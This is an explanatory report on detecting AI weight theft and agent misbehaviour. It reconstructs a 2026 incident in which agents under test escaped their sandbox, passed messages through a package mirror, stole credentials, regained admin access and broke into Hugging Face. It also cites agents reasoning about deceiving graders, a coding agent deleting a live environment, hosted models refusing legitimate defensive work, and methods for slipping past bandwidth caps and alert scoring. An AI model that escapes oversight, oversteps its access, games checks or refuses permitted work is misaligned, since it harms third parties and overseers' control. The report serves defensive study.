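A thief doesn't need all the data in the file. Developers often store each weight as a 16-bit number, but a version rounded to 4 bits still performs reasonably well and is a quarter of the size. Many models also consist partly of separate "experts", only some of which process any given word, and RAND warns that even a quarter of such a model might be dangerous. It advises companies setting a cap to assume that the useful part of the weights is at most a tenth of their size in memory.

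The table shows the effect of three caps on different amounts of data. The lowest is RAND's 5% a year for a one-terabyte model.

| What the thief takes | Size | 100 megabits a second | 1 megabit a second | 12.7 kilobits a second |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full weights | 1 terabyte | 22 hours | 93 days | 20 years |
| 4-bit version | 250 gigabytes | 5.6 hours | 23 days | 5 years |
| A quarter of the 4-bit version | 62.5 gigabytes | 1.4 hours | 5.8 days | 15 months |
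| Source code | 10 megabytes | 0.8 seconds | 80 seconds | 1.8 hours |

The last row shows the main weakness of a cap. Training code, passwords and research notes fit easily into ordinary traffic, and a limit low enough to protect them would stop all useful work.

*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extends RAND's framework to the techniques that make models better or cheaper to train. These techniques can be worth as much as a model. Between 2012 and 2023, better methods halved the computing power language models needed to reach a given level of performance about every eight months. But a technique can leak through a conversation, a conference talk or a glance at a screen, none of which a network sensor would record.

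Brass-Gershovich and colleagues therefore rely mainly on compartmentalisation, meaning that few people and machines hold the complete secret. This can also help detection. If only 12 people have a reason to open a document, a read by anyone else is suspicious, but the same read would mean little if the whole company had access.

Someone can also imitate a model without taking any files, by collecting many of its answers and training another model on them. This traffic passes through the gateway as ordinary customer use. RAND's SL3 includes limits on how fast one customer can query the model, and monitoring for suspicious patterns of questions. Like other anomaly detection, this can raise false alarms, because a large, legitimate customer may also ask many questions.

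### Who can afford a cap

RAND reports that its experts debated limits on output heatedly. Some thought the limits were extremely useful and compatible with normal work, while others thought they were ineffective and very disruptive to that work.

A rough calculation suggests that both groups may have been partly right. Suppose a service is writing answers to 1,000 customers at once, at 50 tokens a second each. A token is a word or part of a word and takes about 4 bytes, so the service sends 200,000 bytes, or 1.6 megabits, a second. That is about 126 times the rate in RAND's SL4 example for a one-terabyte model. A thief could copy the full weights at that speed in 58 days, but using the whole connection would cut off the customers, and the thief would soon be noticed. Compressing the text would reduce the bandwidth the service needs, but probably not by a factor of 126. A research cluster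 that serves 50 employees could operate with far less bandwidth.

The limit can be higher for larger models. A service with the same customers but a ten-terabyte model could set it ten times as high for the same protection. Thiergart and colleagues say their cap assumes that models are much larger than the output that has to leave, and that a company needs other controls if they aren't. They also suggest reducing the output, for instance by removing the model's intermediate reasoning before an answer crosses the boundary.

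A slow outside connection may still be able to carry a model's answers. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, studied bandwidth limits as a way for countries to check that a data centre isn't helping to train a large model. They describe a group of 128 chips with fast links to one another and a very slow link to the outside, which can carry the text of answers but not the far larger volume of data that chips exchange during training. They think companies could build this with small changes to existing equipment.

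For the same reason, a strict cap can make it impractical to train one model across several sites. Thiergart and colleagues would keep each group of machines that holds weights in a single building and move larger amounts of data on encrypted disks. They list the effect on distributed training as an open question.

When Anthropic adopted its ASL-3 standard in May 2025, it said it had set preliminary limits on outgoing bandwidth from the environments that hold its weights, and that its systems could block traffic when unusual bandwidth use suggested theft. It expected to lower the limits over time until stealing the weights undetected became very difficult. Anthropic didn't publish the limits, so outsiders can't place them in the table above. Other developers have published little detail.

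### Inside the accelerators

Host sensors mostly record what programs ask the operating system to do, such as opening a file. Once an inference server has loaded a model's weights into its accelerators, it can keep them there for days or weeks without needing to open the weights file again. A rule that looks for reads of that file therefore won't detect someone reading the weights from the accelerators' memory.

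*CloakLM* (Jain, Go and Mahajan, 2026) describes three positions from which an attacker might copy a model's weights from accelerator memory without running a program on the server: another machine in the same data centre, a different customer's accelerator on the same high-speed links, or a device physically attached to the hardware. The weights are unencrypted in this memory because the accelerator has to read them very quickly for every answer. Serving software also tends to store them in a regular order, which makes a raw copy easier to interpret.

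Their remedy, CloakLM, scrambles that order so that the serving software can still find each piece but an outsider's copy is hard to reassemble. In tests with two families of open models, answers were almost as fast as before. Jain and colleagues aim only to make theft harder, and the method doesn't help if an attacker controls the server's operating system. It also gives no warning of theft, so a company would have to detect it through byte counts from the switches between accelerators, logs from the network used to manage the hardware, and physical inspections.

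Remote direct memory access (RDMA), which AI clusters use to move data quickly between machines, creates a related blind spot. The operating system helps set up an RDMA connection, but the network card then reads and writes memory without involving the kernel in each transfer. A sensor such as Falco, which monitors system calls, may therefore record the setup but miss the transfers. This can leave a very large amount of traffic unseen, because RDMA links carry most of the data in a large training run. Counters on the network cards and switches still record how many bytes moved between which machines, and staff can compare these totals with the jobs the orchestrator has scheduled.

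### Enclaves that also exclude the sensors

Many experts want to protect the weights with confidential computing, in which the hardware creates an enclave that even the machine's owner can't look into. RAND found overwhelming agreement that this was an important next step, although in 2024 the technology for accelerators was not yet ready for general use. The experts whom Gekker and colleagues consulted ranked it fourth among priorities in AI security, and ranked a tamper-proof hardware module for weights eighth.

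An enclave hides its contents from host sensors as well as from intruders, so security staff cannot see which program is using the weights or what it does with them. Instead, they get attestation, a signed statement from the hardware about the code it has loaded. The analysis module can raise an alert when this statement is unexpected, much as Tripwire would for a changed program.

Attestation is only as useful as the review of the approved code. RAND would allow only audited, signed code that can return only the model's answers. Thiergart and colleagues warn that an attacker might combine several approved operations to extract data that none of them would reveal alone, and that current products have no mechanism to prevent this. A sensor outside the enclave could still record how much data came out, so it remains useful to cap and count the outgoing bytes.

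Current hardware has other gaps. According to Thiergart and colleagues, the memory isolation in Nvidia's Blackwell accelerators depends on an enclave in the server's main processor, and manufacturers don't claim to protect against physical attacks. Jain and colleagues say that this kind of isolation adds a delay of roughly 10% to 20% and that most companies still run their models without it. They also say that current enclaves control who can read the accelerator's memory but don't encrypt its contents.

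### When the permitted work looks like an attack

An agent assigned to find security flaws may scan a network, try passwords and run code that exploits a weakness. Each of these actions matches an intrusion detection signature. One scan on an ordinary server might be worth waking an analyst for, but on a cluster that tests agents all day, scans are routine.

If an AI company's agents make 200 scans a day in assigned tests and one agent also makes an unauthorised scan, a sensor that detects every scan produces 201 alerts, of which only one (0.5%) matters. The company could instead record the permitted targets for each task and have the analysis module raise an alert only when a scan's target isn't on the list. If two of the 200 legitimate scans then fail to match because someone forgot to update a list, staff have three alerts to read, one of which is real.

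As with other benign triggers, the remedy is a record of what the company has permitted, here with a separate identity for each agent and task. Gekker and colleagues' experts ranked detailed, auditable permissions for agents third in importance. The record doesn't help when an agent misuses a target it is allowed to contact, as happened with the package mirror in the July 2026 intrusion.

An agent can also cause great damage without crossing any boundary. *Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, 2026) describes a case from December 2025 in which a coding agent at Amazon's cloud business, assigned to fix a routine bug, deleted the live environment to rebuild it and caused a 13-hour outage. The incident involved no stolen password or unknown address, so a sensor looking for an intruder would have detected little. Requiring a person to approve the deletion of live systems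 would have been more useful than a better detector.

Bollinger and colleagues interviewed 14 experts and listed 12 traces by which outsiders might recognise an AI system beyond human control. They rate activity that continues without rest or at inhuman speed as a weak sign, because it is easy to imitate. It is even less useful inside an AI company, where every agent works that way. They rate output far more thorough than the task required, and advanced skill applied to a trivial goal, as strong signs. Both are plausible, but agents often do more than they were asked, and nobody has measured how many false alarms these signs would cause. The list predates the July 2026 intrusion, and Bollinger and colleagues had no confirmed case to test it on.

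They also recommend watching for traffic to the companies that provide AI models, because an agent that has left its environment still needs a model to decide what to do next. Most organisations can easily flag an unexplained connection from a server to such a provider. At a company that runs its own models, the agent's requests go to the company's inference servers, along with millions of legitimate ones. The nearest equivalent there is to match every request to an approved task and investigate any computing time left unaccounted for.

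Thiergart and colleagues classify a model that tries to copy itself or sabotage research as a kind of insider threat. They expect many of their defences against states to work against it too, but their draft contains no measures designed specifically for it. Unlike a human insider, the model may help write the detection rules or maintain the machines that run them. A company can reduce this risk by denying agents permission to change the rules or logs that apply to their own work, and by copying those logs to a system that no agent can reach.

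## Breaches by AI agents in 2026 and what the sensors reported

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing left their sandbox and broke into Hugging Face. Both companies had sensors running and have published accounts of the incident, so outsiders can compare what each company's sensors recorded with how its staff responded.

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit security flaws. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full abilities. OpenAI attributes most of the activity to an unreleased research model trained to be persistent, and a smaller part to GPT-5.6 Sol. The agents guessed that Hugging Face might hold the test's solutions and went to look for them.

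### Early signs at OpenAI

Artifactory, the package mirror, was one of the few services the agents could reach from the sandbox. On 12 May, an agent that needed a missing file left a note there: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" Other agents found such notes and wrote their own, and the mirror became a message board. The shared credential OpenAI had given the agents for downloading packages also let them write files, so a rule that flags forbidden access would not have triggered. Counting the files written by workloads that were only supposed to download packages might have revealed the board.

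By 26 May, agents had used a flaw in Artifactory to reach the internet. Around that date, an OpenAI team noticed some forbidden internet access and an agent using the message board. OpenAI's report doesn't say whether the team told the security staff. Agents were still exchanging messages through Artifactory in June.

The port-sweep alert came on Saturday 27 June. A port sweep is a kind of network scan, and agents that look for security flaws may scan as part of their work, so the alert alone was ambiguous. But the responders traced the sweep to an ExploitGym run and learned that the agents were using Artifactory as a message board and as a route to other machines. The on-call staff then advised that there was no need to stop the run.

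They apparently didn't know that agents had obtained administrator credentials for Artifactory the evening before. On 29 June, while the run was still going, agents began executing their own commands on the Artifactory server.

Responders discovered the breach only after the agents' heavy use made Artifactory unavailable late on 4 July. A monitoring alert the next day, nine days after the agents became administrators, led them to an unauthorised user account, unauthorised repositories and scripts that could run commands. OpenAI took the server offline, revoked the agents' credentials and built a replacement with the known flaw blocked.

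According to OpenAI, the leaders in charge of detection and response did not know at this point about the message board or why it mattered. The responders of 27 June had already identified it. Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI believed it had fixed the problem. It resumed cyber evaluations on 7 July.

On 6 July, the new server rejected three attempts to reach outside addresses, which was evidence that agents were still trying to get out. An agent succeeded at 00:06 UTC on 8 July. That afternoon, the agents rebuilt their message board using a different mechanism.

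### Fifty-eight hours at Hugging Face

On 9 July, the agents took over a test application that a customer of the cloud company Modal had left open to the internet, and used it as an outside base. On 10 July, an agent found 14 Hugging Face user credentials in a public dataset. The agents entered Hugging Face's production systems the next morning. The times below come from OpenAI's report, except those for the administrator credential and the last action. Those two come from *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, in which the IT company noze summarizes Hugging Face's reconstruction.

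| Time (UTC) | Event | Time since the first leak |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Saturday 11 July, 04:38 | A data-processing worker opens a malicious dataset and reveals its own credentials | |
| 05:04 | The credentials are on the agents' message board | 26 minutes |
| 16:07 | The agents run their first command on a worker | 11.5 hours |
| 22:43 | A stolen credential gives them administrator rights over several clusters | 18 hours |
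| Sunday 12 July, 22:59 | Their outside base joins Hugging Face's private network | 42 hours |
| Monday 13 July, 00:50 | They copy private source code | 44 hours |
| 14:14 | The last recorded action, after staff cut network access | 58 hours |

OpenAI puts the administrator access later than 22:43, closer to midnight. The companies also disagree by several hours about when the agents gained control of the outside base on 9 July, probably because they worked from different logs.

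The agents shared the stolen credentials within half an hour, faster than most teams could have revoked them. After that they were slow enough that a person could have interrupted the attack if they had received an alert. An alert at 04:38 would have given a responder more than 11 hours before the first command, and one at 16:07 would still have left six and a half hours before the agents could control several clusters.

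The agents ran code on 41 workers and downloaded four private code repositories. According to Hugging Face's summary, reproduced in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026), the only customer content they accessed was five datasets apparently connected to the tests and their solutions.

### Signals that did not add up

According to noze, several layers of Hugging Face's security software, including the sensors on running programs and the SIEM software, recorded signs of the attack while it was under way. But noze says the system did not raise the severity of the alerts as it should have, and nobody connected them in time.

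Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), a detailed timeline of the attack, reconstructs about 17,600 of the agents' actions. Most of these failed, as Fortune (2026) reports, and the few that succeeded were hard to pick out. Constellation Research's *Hugging Face OpenAI attack postmortem points to lack of AI agent visibility* quotes Hugging Face's description of having to correlate thousands of weak signals across several systems while the agent kept trying new routes.

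SANS, a security training institute, published a similar account by Rob T. Lee, its former chief of research. He says each early probe looked too minor on its own to meet the threshold for passing an alert to a person. Lee helped write the post-mortem he describes and tells readers to discount his enthusiasm.

Hugging Face says the agents worked from a swarm of short-lived sandboxes, which would have made this worse. Suppose each suspicious request scores 10 points and a total of 80 alerts an analyst. A hundred such requests from one address total 1,000 points. If each comes from a different address, a module that adds up points by source never gets past 10 for any address. Adding them up by target brings the total back to 1,000, because all the requests are aimed at the same data-processing service. But a popular service also collects many harmless errors from legitimate users, so the threshold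 for a target has to be higher than for a source.

Kaspersky's *Lessons from the Hugging Face breach caused by OpenAI agents* makes the harsher claim that Hugging Face's defences blocked numerous attempts over several days and nobody reacted. Kaspersky sells security products, and Hugging Face's first disclosure doesn't mention these blocked attempts. Kaspersky's advice about blocked attacks is sensible whether or not the claim is true. SIEM software often files a blocked attack under routine information because the defence worked, but hundreds of blocked attempts in a short time mean that somebody is looking for a way in. OpenAI's three rejected requests on 6 July are a small example, although three errors would be easy to miss in a busy log.

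Constellation Research concludes that the main lesson is a lack of visibility into what agents do. The evidence from Hugging Face only partly supports this, because the logs had recorded the agents' traffic and the analysis was weaker than the sensors. The agents had encoded much of that traffic, and according to noze, an ordinary search of the logs found only a quarter of the secrets they had taken. Investigators found the rest after they worked out the encoding.

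Some older methods were useful after the attack. Flow records showed that nobody had copied the dataset service's internal database in bulk, although the agents had read from it. Hugging Face also compared its published software with stored hashes, the same check that Tripwire made in 1992, and found no changes.

Hash checks could not resolve every case, because the agents had scattered code from their test across the machines, and it looked much like the hidden tools that intruders install to keep control. Red Sky Alliance's *Rebuilding Hugging Face*, a reprint of a news report on the post-mortem, says that staff rebuilt every system they were unsure of, about a third of the company's infrastructure.

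The same post-mortem lists signs that the intruder was not a person. The agents repeated steps that had already worked, followed sophisticated attacks with pointless commands, left encryption keys behind and filled logs with thousands of lines of incoherent text. Bollinger and colleagues rated advanced skill applied to a trivial goal as a strong sign of an AI system beyond human control, and this fits agents that broke into a company to get the answers to a test. The clumsiness is a less dependable sign because later models may not be as clumsy.

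### When a person acted, and the weekend

Neither Hugging Face's first disclosure nor OpenAI's report gives the time of the first alert at Hugging Face, but the published dates narrow down when staff recognised the intrusion. In its disclosure, published on Thursday 16 July, Hugging Face said it had detected the intrusion "earlier this week". Taken literally, that means Monday 13 July, the day staff cut off the agents' network access. The last action was at 14:14 UTC (10:14 in New York and 16:14 in Paris), so the attack, which had run all weekend, ended during office hours.

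About two-thirds of the roughly 17,600 recorded actions took place over the weekend. By noze's count, 7,677 were on Saturday 11 July and 3,892 on Sunday 12 July. OpenAI had restarted its evaluations on a Tuesday, and the agents took about four days to find a way in. Nothing published suggests that they chose the weekend.

Hugging Face has since changed its alerting so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes "any day of the week", which suggests that this did not reliably happen before. Faster paging alone would not have been enough, because it depends on the software scoring signals well. If the software never rated the signals as serious, it would not have paged anyone on a weekday either, though staff at their desks might have noticed an odd pattern in the queue of low-priority alerts.

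OpenAI's three main alerts, on 27 June, 5 July and 19 July, also all fell on a weekend. With only three alerts, this could easily be chance, and OpenAI's staff responded to each one. OpenAI's report doesn't address whether the on-call staff on 27 June had the authority, or felt they had it, to stop a research team's evaluation on a Saturday.

### How OpenAI learned what its agents had done

Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July without knowing whose agents had attacked it. OpenAI, one of its customers, asked on 17 July whether OpenAI's data was affected.

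At 12:03 UTC on 19 July, OpenAI's monitoring tool reported unusual requests to its identity services from accounts connected with Artifactory. This activity was separate from the attack on Hugging Face. Agents running on a different internal model had found a signing key and other material that the earlier agents had left in Artifactory, and used it to make themselves administrators again.

The alert was correct and staff acted on it, but not quickly enough to prevent further damage. At 14:43, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool's sensors. At 15:59, they gained full control of the machine beneath their container, and at 16:48 they created an administrator account. Responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37, more than five and a half hours after the alert. OpenAI's report describes no tampering with the sensors, but an intruder with those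 credentials might have been able to tamper with them. NIST advises keeping the detection system on a separate network to guard against this danger.

During the investigation, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among the files its agents had stored on an outside account, and on 20 July it asked Hugging Face to revoke them. Willison (2026) notes in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that Hugging Face had already revoked credentials on OpenAI's list while responding to its own break-in. Hugging Face had also found the address of OpenAI's Artifactory server and the same outside account, so the two companies were evidently investigating the same intruder.

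Agents had been reaching the internet for eleven and a half days when the alert fired on 19 July. They had also regained administrator access to Artifactory on 13 July, eight days after responders dealt with the same kind of compromise, and no alert led anyone to it for another six days. Hugging Face stopped the attack on its own systems within 58 hours of the first leak. That is much shorter than Mandiant's median dwell time of 14 days, but the agents did most of the damage in the first day.

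Paganini (2026) relays a Reuters report that OpenAI noticed only well after Hugging Face had contained the threat and somebody had alerted the FBI. OpenAI said the Reuters story had several inaccuracies but did not specify them. OpenAI's later report supports the main point, because it dates the end of the attack to 13 July and the discovery of the link to 20 July.

### Where each failure lay

A breach can go unnoticed because no sensor recorded it, because the analysis missed what a sensor had recorded, or because a person made the wrong decision about a correct alert. Each calls for a different remedy. The published accounts suggest the following classification:

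| Date | What was available | Likely failure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 12–26 May | OpenAI's records of notes in Artifactory | Missed analysis |
| About 26 May | An OpenAI team's sighting of forbidden internet access | Wrong decision, or none |
| 27 June | OpenAI's port-sweep alert and what responders learned from it | Wrong decision |
| 26 June–5 July | Traces of administrator access to Artifactory | Missed analysis |
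| 7 July | Evidence of a full compromise of Artifactory | Wrong decision to restart |
| 8–13 July | OpenAI's later record of outgoing requests through Artifactory | Missing sensor or missed analysis |
| 11–13 July | Hugging Face's signals from several layers | Missed analysis |

The row for 8–13 July is the least certain. OpenAI has dated its agents' outside requests to the minute, so records existed. Some may have come from the agents' own transcripts rather than from sensors, and OpenAI's decision to install more sensors on its machines suggests that there were gaps. Log entries under the shared credential were also hard to trace to one workload until OpenAI withdrew the credential on 5 and 6 July.

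Calling the 7 July restart a wrong decision relies on hindsight. OpenAI had found a flaw, blocked it, reported it to the software's maker and replaced the server. That would be a respectable response to an ordinary intruder, who would not then be let back into the system. But the restarted tests gave agents the same kind of tasks and access to the same kind of server, and within about a day the agents had found another way out.

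The decision of 27 June is harder to defend. The responders had confirmed that the activity was real and knew roughly how the agents were doing it, so false alarms don't explain the decision. Perhaps they saw the activity as part of a security test in which the agents were supposed to attack things.

Stopping the run would probably have prevented the commands of 29 June and the outage of 4 July. It is less clear that it would have prevented the break-in at Hugging Face, because the July agents behind it came from new runs and used a different flaw. A stop followed by a quick restart might have led to the same result. A pause long enough to find out why agents kept trying to leave would have been more likely to prevent the break-in.

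OpenAI has since worked out part of the reason. No model has ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and some may be impossible. Those 198 make up 22% of the tasks but 93% of the ones agents discussed on the message board, so a task no model had solved was about 47 times as likely to be discussed there as one that some model had. Agents were also more likely to probe the sandbox and join the discussion the longer OpenAI let them work. Security staff could use both facts to decide which runs to watch most closely, giving more attention to an agent that has spent hours on a never-solved task than to the same agent in its first ten minutes on an easy one.

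### Who noticed the agents' other breaches

The agents entered several other systems. The table compares these breaches with the attack on Hugging Face and includes two cases that outside researchers attribute to OpenAI's agents.

| System entered | Way in | First known detection | Detected by |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hugging Face user accounts, from 13 May | Exposed user credentials | After OpenAI's August report, for the probing of the site | An independent researcher |
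| OpenAI's Artifactory, from 26 June | A flaw in the software | Related port sweep on 27 June, full compromise on 5 July | OpenAI's monitoring |
| Test application hosted on Modal, 9 July | A flaw in an application open to the internet | While Hugging Face was stopping the attack | Hugging Face |
| Account at an artifact storage service, 9 July | An exposed credential | By 20 July | Both companies' investigators |
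| Hugging Face production systems, 11 July | A malicious dataset | Probably 13 July | Hugging Face's monitoring |
| OpenAI's research cluster, 19 July | Keys left behind by earlier agents | 19 July | OpenAI's monitoring |
| RubyGems software repository, and a dormant German wiki | Not described | Undated | Outside researchers |

OpenAI's alarms fired only for activity inside its own network. The evidence about every system outside it came from the victim, an outside researcher or a later investigation. A company that tests agents therefore has to examine what they send out, as well as watch for damage to its own servers, because the machines receiving that traffic belong to others and may have no sensors.

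The May case has drawn the sharpest criticism. Independent researcher Jonas Wiedermann-Moeller says in *OpenAI’s rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times, that the agents used two hijacked accounts to send oddly formatted files to Hugging Face's servers as early as 13 May. He and other researchers thought the agents were looking for ways into the network, but found no evidence that the agents got in that month. He argues that OpenAI could have prevented the July attack if it had caught this activity. Sydney Von Arx of the Nightingale Collective, an AI safety group, calls the May hacking a "clear warning sign".

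OpenAI replied that it had already disclosed the May event and had privately told Hugging Face about the new findings. Its August report mentions an agent that used an exposed Hugging Face credential on 13 May to look for a file, but the researchers say the probing went beyond what that report describes. The Straits Times also reports that OpenAI has acknowledged some of its agents' incidents only after outsiders made them public.

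Detecting the May activity would have given OpenAI two more months to act before the July incident, but the company restarted the tests despite warnings on 27 June and 5 July. An earlier alert would probably have helped only if it had reached somebody who treated agents leaving the sandbox as a reason to stop the tests.

Schneier, a security writer, asks why prosecutors have not charged OpenAI under the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, and compares the case with the Morris worm of 1988, another experiment that got out of control. But Robert Morris released his worm deliberately, while nobody at OpenAI appears to have wanted its agents to enter Hugging Face. If a court considered whether OpenAI had been reckless, the alerts of 27 June and 5 July would presumably matter a good deal.

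Most of what outsiders know about those alerts comes from OpenAI. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, examined the agents' behaviour with Redwood Research. They took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, which they valued at about $400,000. OpenAI chose the period they examined, 26 June to 13 July, and almost all the transcripts they read date from 7 July or later. The review did not cover OpenAI's own investigation or its planned remedies. OpenAI hired the security firm CrowdStrike and other advisers to check key findings, but no independent party has published an assessment of why staff decided as they did.

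### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI's first measures were to block ExploitGym completely, remove Artifactory from the research environment and, on 25 July, stop all use of the research model that had led the attack. Its longer-term plan covers every stage at which detection failed, but OpenAI says many of the changes are still in progress.

To record more, OpenAI is setting a common minimum for monitoring across its research environments, covering identity and permissions, network traffic and the control plane. More host sensors will look for unusual workloads and programs that gain unauthorized privileges. OpenAI will also add intrusion detection to the connections it still permits and check them for data theft and unusual volumes. Monitoring these connections matters most for detecting another breach like July's, because the agents left through a permitted service. OpenAI is also adding decoys,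 and automated probes that regularly test whether the controls and alarms work.

On 19 July, responders had to find and stop runs while agents were still taking over machines, and OpenAI did not fully block new runs until 20 July. To act faster, it is building tools that can halt all evaluations of a given workload, agent or task at once.

The most important change may be OpenAI's new rule for severe alerts, which page the safety, security and research teams. If the teams can't establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. The rule would not have allowed what happened on 27 June, when staff confirmed that the activity was real and let it continue. Had it applied to the alert of 19 July, the pause would have come by about 13:03, an hour and forty minutes before the agents read the stored secrets. This assumes 30 minutes to notify staff, which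 is OpenAI's target, and another 30 to decide.

Such a rule makes false alarms disruptive again. If a company ran a million agent tasks a day and its monitor wrongly paged staff about one in 100,000, staff would get ten false pages a day and could spend up to five hours ruling them out, with research on hold whenever they failed. After a few months, researchers might well press for a higher threshold. OpenAI has not published a false positive rate, so outsiders can't judge how long the rule is likely to last. OpenAI is also working on a way to end evaluations automatically if nobody answers a page, which would make each false alarm more disruptive.

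OpenAI is putting much of its effort into chain-of-thought monitoring. A chain of thought is the text in which a model works through a problem before it acts. The monitoring software checks this text and the agent's actions for signs of cheating, data theft or attempts to get around security. OpenAI had used such monitors mainly on its internal coding agents, not on research workloads like ExploitGym. It now aims to cover every workload in which a model can use tools.

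OpenAI claims that its current monitor, had it been running in July, would have caught the early activity and paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face, which means before 04:38 UTC on 10 July. This is the company's own estimate, and no outside test supports it. OpenAI also improved its searches for this kind of behaviour after it knew what the agents had done. Snort's rules similarly did much better in Holm's test on attacks that their writers could have known about.

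The claim is still plausible. OpenAI says the agents were very explicit in their reasoning about trying to deceive the software that graded them. Some tried to erase or alter their outputs, but none of the attempts OpenAI observed changed the logs that its monitors read. It would have been easier to detect intent from such plain statements than from a request to a package mirror picked up by a network sensor. Monitors that read reasoning would lose this advantage with a model that reasoned less openly.

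A fairer test would run the monitor over several months of ordinary evaluations, include kinds of misbehaviour its designers had not seen, and count both missed breaches and false alarms.

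## Language models as alert analysts, 2023–2026

OpenAI's monitor checks what the company's own agents write, but a language model can also process alerts from ordinary sensors and select the ones a person needs to see. Security vendors began offering tools for this in 2023. *OpenSec* (Barnes, 2026) cites a count of more than 50 start-ups working on them by late 2025.

### From an alert to a decision

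Usually the sensors and rules stay as they are, and the model receives only the alerts they raise. In the example of server 17, software would gather the related events: the read of model B's weights, the upload, and whatever else the program did that night. It would add context, such as which model the server normally runs, who owns the account, and whether anyone had planned to move model B. The software then sends all this to the model and prompts it for a judgement with reasons. The model can close the alert, escalate it to an analyst, or request another search, for example for other servers that have contacted the same address. The software runs that search, adds the result and prompts the model again, up to a fixed number of rounds.

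Some systems divide the work among several agents. In *CORTEX* (2025), one agent chooses an investigation procedure, others query the SIEM software and lists of known threats, and another weighs the results and makes a decision about the alert.

The language model can use information that nobody has turned into a rule. For server 17, this could be an engineer's message about moving model B to a new supplier. But if the engineer told nobody, the model has no more information about the move than the rules contained.

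### Alerts rather than raw records

A company could instead ask a model to classify every raw event, but this would be expensive. Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026), in *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*, measured costs of $0.016 to $0.109 an alert with GPT-4.1, which OpenAI released in April 2025. At those prices, investigating the hypothetical cluster's 5,090 daily alerts would cost $81 to $555 a day, while investigating all 50 million daily events would cost at least $800,000. Classifying an event without searching for evidence would be cheaper, but the model would still have to process 50 million events a day.

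A general-purpose model also makes a poor first filter. *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security* (2026) compared detectors on records of AI agents' sessions, including some in which an attacker had tampered with the agents' tools. A Qwen model with no training for the task caught 73.2% of the malicious sessions and wrongly flagged 7.3% of the sessions in which no attack took effect. Raising the threshold to limit false positives to 5% reduced the share of malicious sessions caught to 0.7%, because the model gave many sessions the same confidence score.

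XGBoost, a conventional machine-learning method based on decision trees, caught 93.6% within the same limit. A small Llama model trained for the task caught 99.3%, so language models can do this work, but apparently not well without such training.

### Hugging Face's triage and forensic work

Hugging Face had model-based triage running before the July 2026 breach. The company says the triage separates real signals from daily noise in its security records, and that linking those signals revealed the compromise. It doesn't say when this happened or whether the model had dismissed earlier signals. In noze's account, nobody connected the alerts in time. Both accounts could be true if the system connected them late. The case suggests that such triage can help find a real intrusion, but not that it does so quickly.

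The staff then ran analysis agents over the log of more than 17,000 attacker events. The agents rebuilt the timeline, listed traces of the intruder, identified the credentials it had touched, and separated real damage from decoy activity. In its later technical timeline, Hugging Face grouped the intruder's actions into about 6,280 clusters.

The company estimates that this took hours instead of the usual days, but it published no comparison with a human team. The estimate is plausible, since a person who spent ten seconds on each of 17,000 events would need 47 hours just to read them. It does not cover how many mistakes the agents made.

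Hugging Face first tried frontier models hosted by other companies. The providers' safety guardrails blocked the requests, which contained real attack commands and exploit code. Hugging Face therefore ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese laboratory Z.ai, on its own machines. This also kept the attacker's data, and the credentials in it, inside the company.

### Why hosted models refuse defenders

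*Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) studied 2,390 requests from a US competition in which student teams defend live systems against professional attackers. Three models from 2024 refused or evaded 12.2% of the requests. The rate was 18.9% for incident response, 34.3% for malware analysis and 43.8% for strengthening a system's defences.

The models refused no requests for log analysis, the task Hugging Face was doing. But Hugging Face's logs were full of attack code, so guardrails may have treated its requests more like malware analysis.

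Models refused more often when told that the work was authorised, rejecting 21.8% of requests that mentioned authorisation and 11.6% of the others. When Campbell and colleagues removed the mention from the first group, refusals fell to 13.7%. The researchers suggest that models have learned to treat such claims as a trick, which is understandable because attackers make them too.

*A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (2026) proposes that providers judge what a request would accomplish. Its criteria are how much the answer would contribute to an attack, how dangerous that attack would be, how much the answer would help defenders, how often legitimate users ask for it, and how technically complex it is. Under this policy, a model should probably answer a request to list the stolen credentials in an attack log, since the attacker already has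 them.

Hugging Face advises companies to prepare for incidents by choosing and testing a model they can run themselves. Testing matters because a model's size is a poor predictor of how well it triages alerts. Tsegai and colleagues ran several open-weight models in the same triage software on 54 attack alerts and 246 harmless ones. Qwen3.5, with 9 billion parameters, caught 50 of the attacks and escalated one harmless alert. GPT-OSS, with 120 billion, caught 33, and Llama 3.1, with 8 billion, caught five.

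### How often the models are wrong

In their main test, Tsegai and colleagues replayed recordings of a four-day attack through SIEM software. GPT-4.1 started each case with a single alert and had to search for the rest of the evidence. The attack produced 225 of the 1,247 alerts.

The team tried five common ways of organising the work, from a few quick searches to repeated self-checking. The best, which was also the simplest and cheapest, missed 40.4% of the attack alerts, and the worst missed 70.2%.

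The search records help explain the misses. In a method called ReAct, the model chooses each search after reading the previous result. With this method, the model closed 98.6% of attack alerts when its searches found nothing, and 30.3% when at least one search found something. An empty result may mean only that the model searched for the wrong thing.

Asking the model to review its own decisions made them less accurate. In one method, the review corrected 16 wrong decisions but changed 79 correct ones to wrong ones. In four of the five methods, the model also found less evidence before closing an alert than before escalating one, although a closed alert may never be reviewed again.

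The team then built its own system, AIDA, in which one agent investigates and proposes a decision, a second challenges the proposal without seeing the first agent's private reasoning, and a third decides. The third agent can close an alert only if there is evidence of a harmless explanation or the search was reasonably complete. AIDA missed seven of the 225 attack alerts (3.1%) and wrongly escalated 12 of the 1,022 harmless ones. Each alert took 13 seconds and cost about $0.11 to process.

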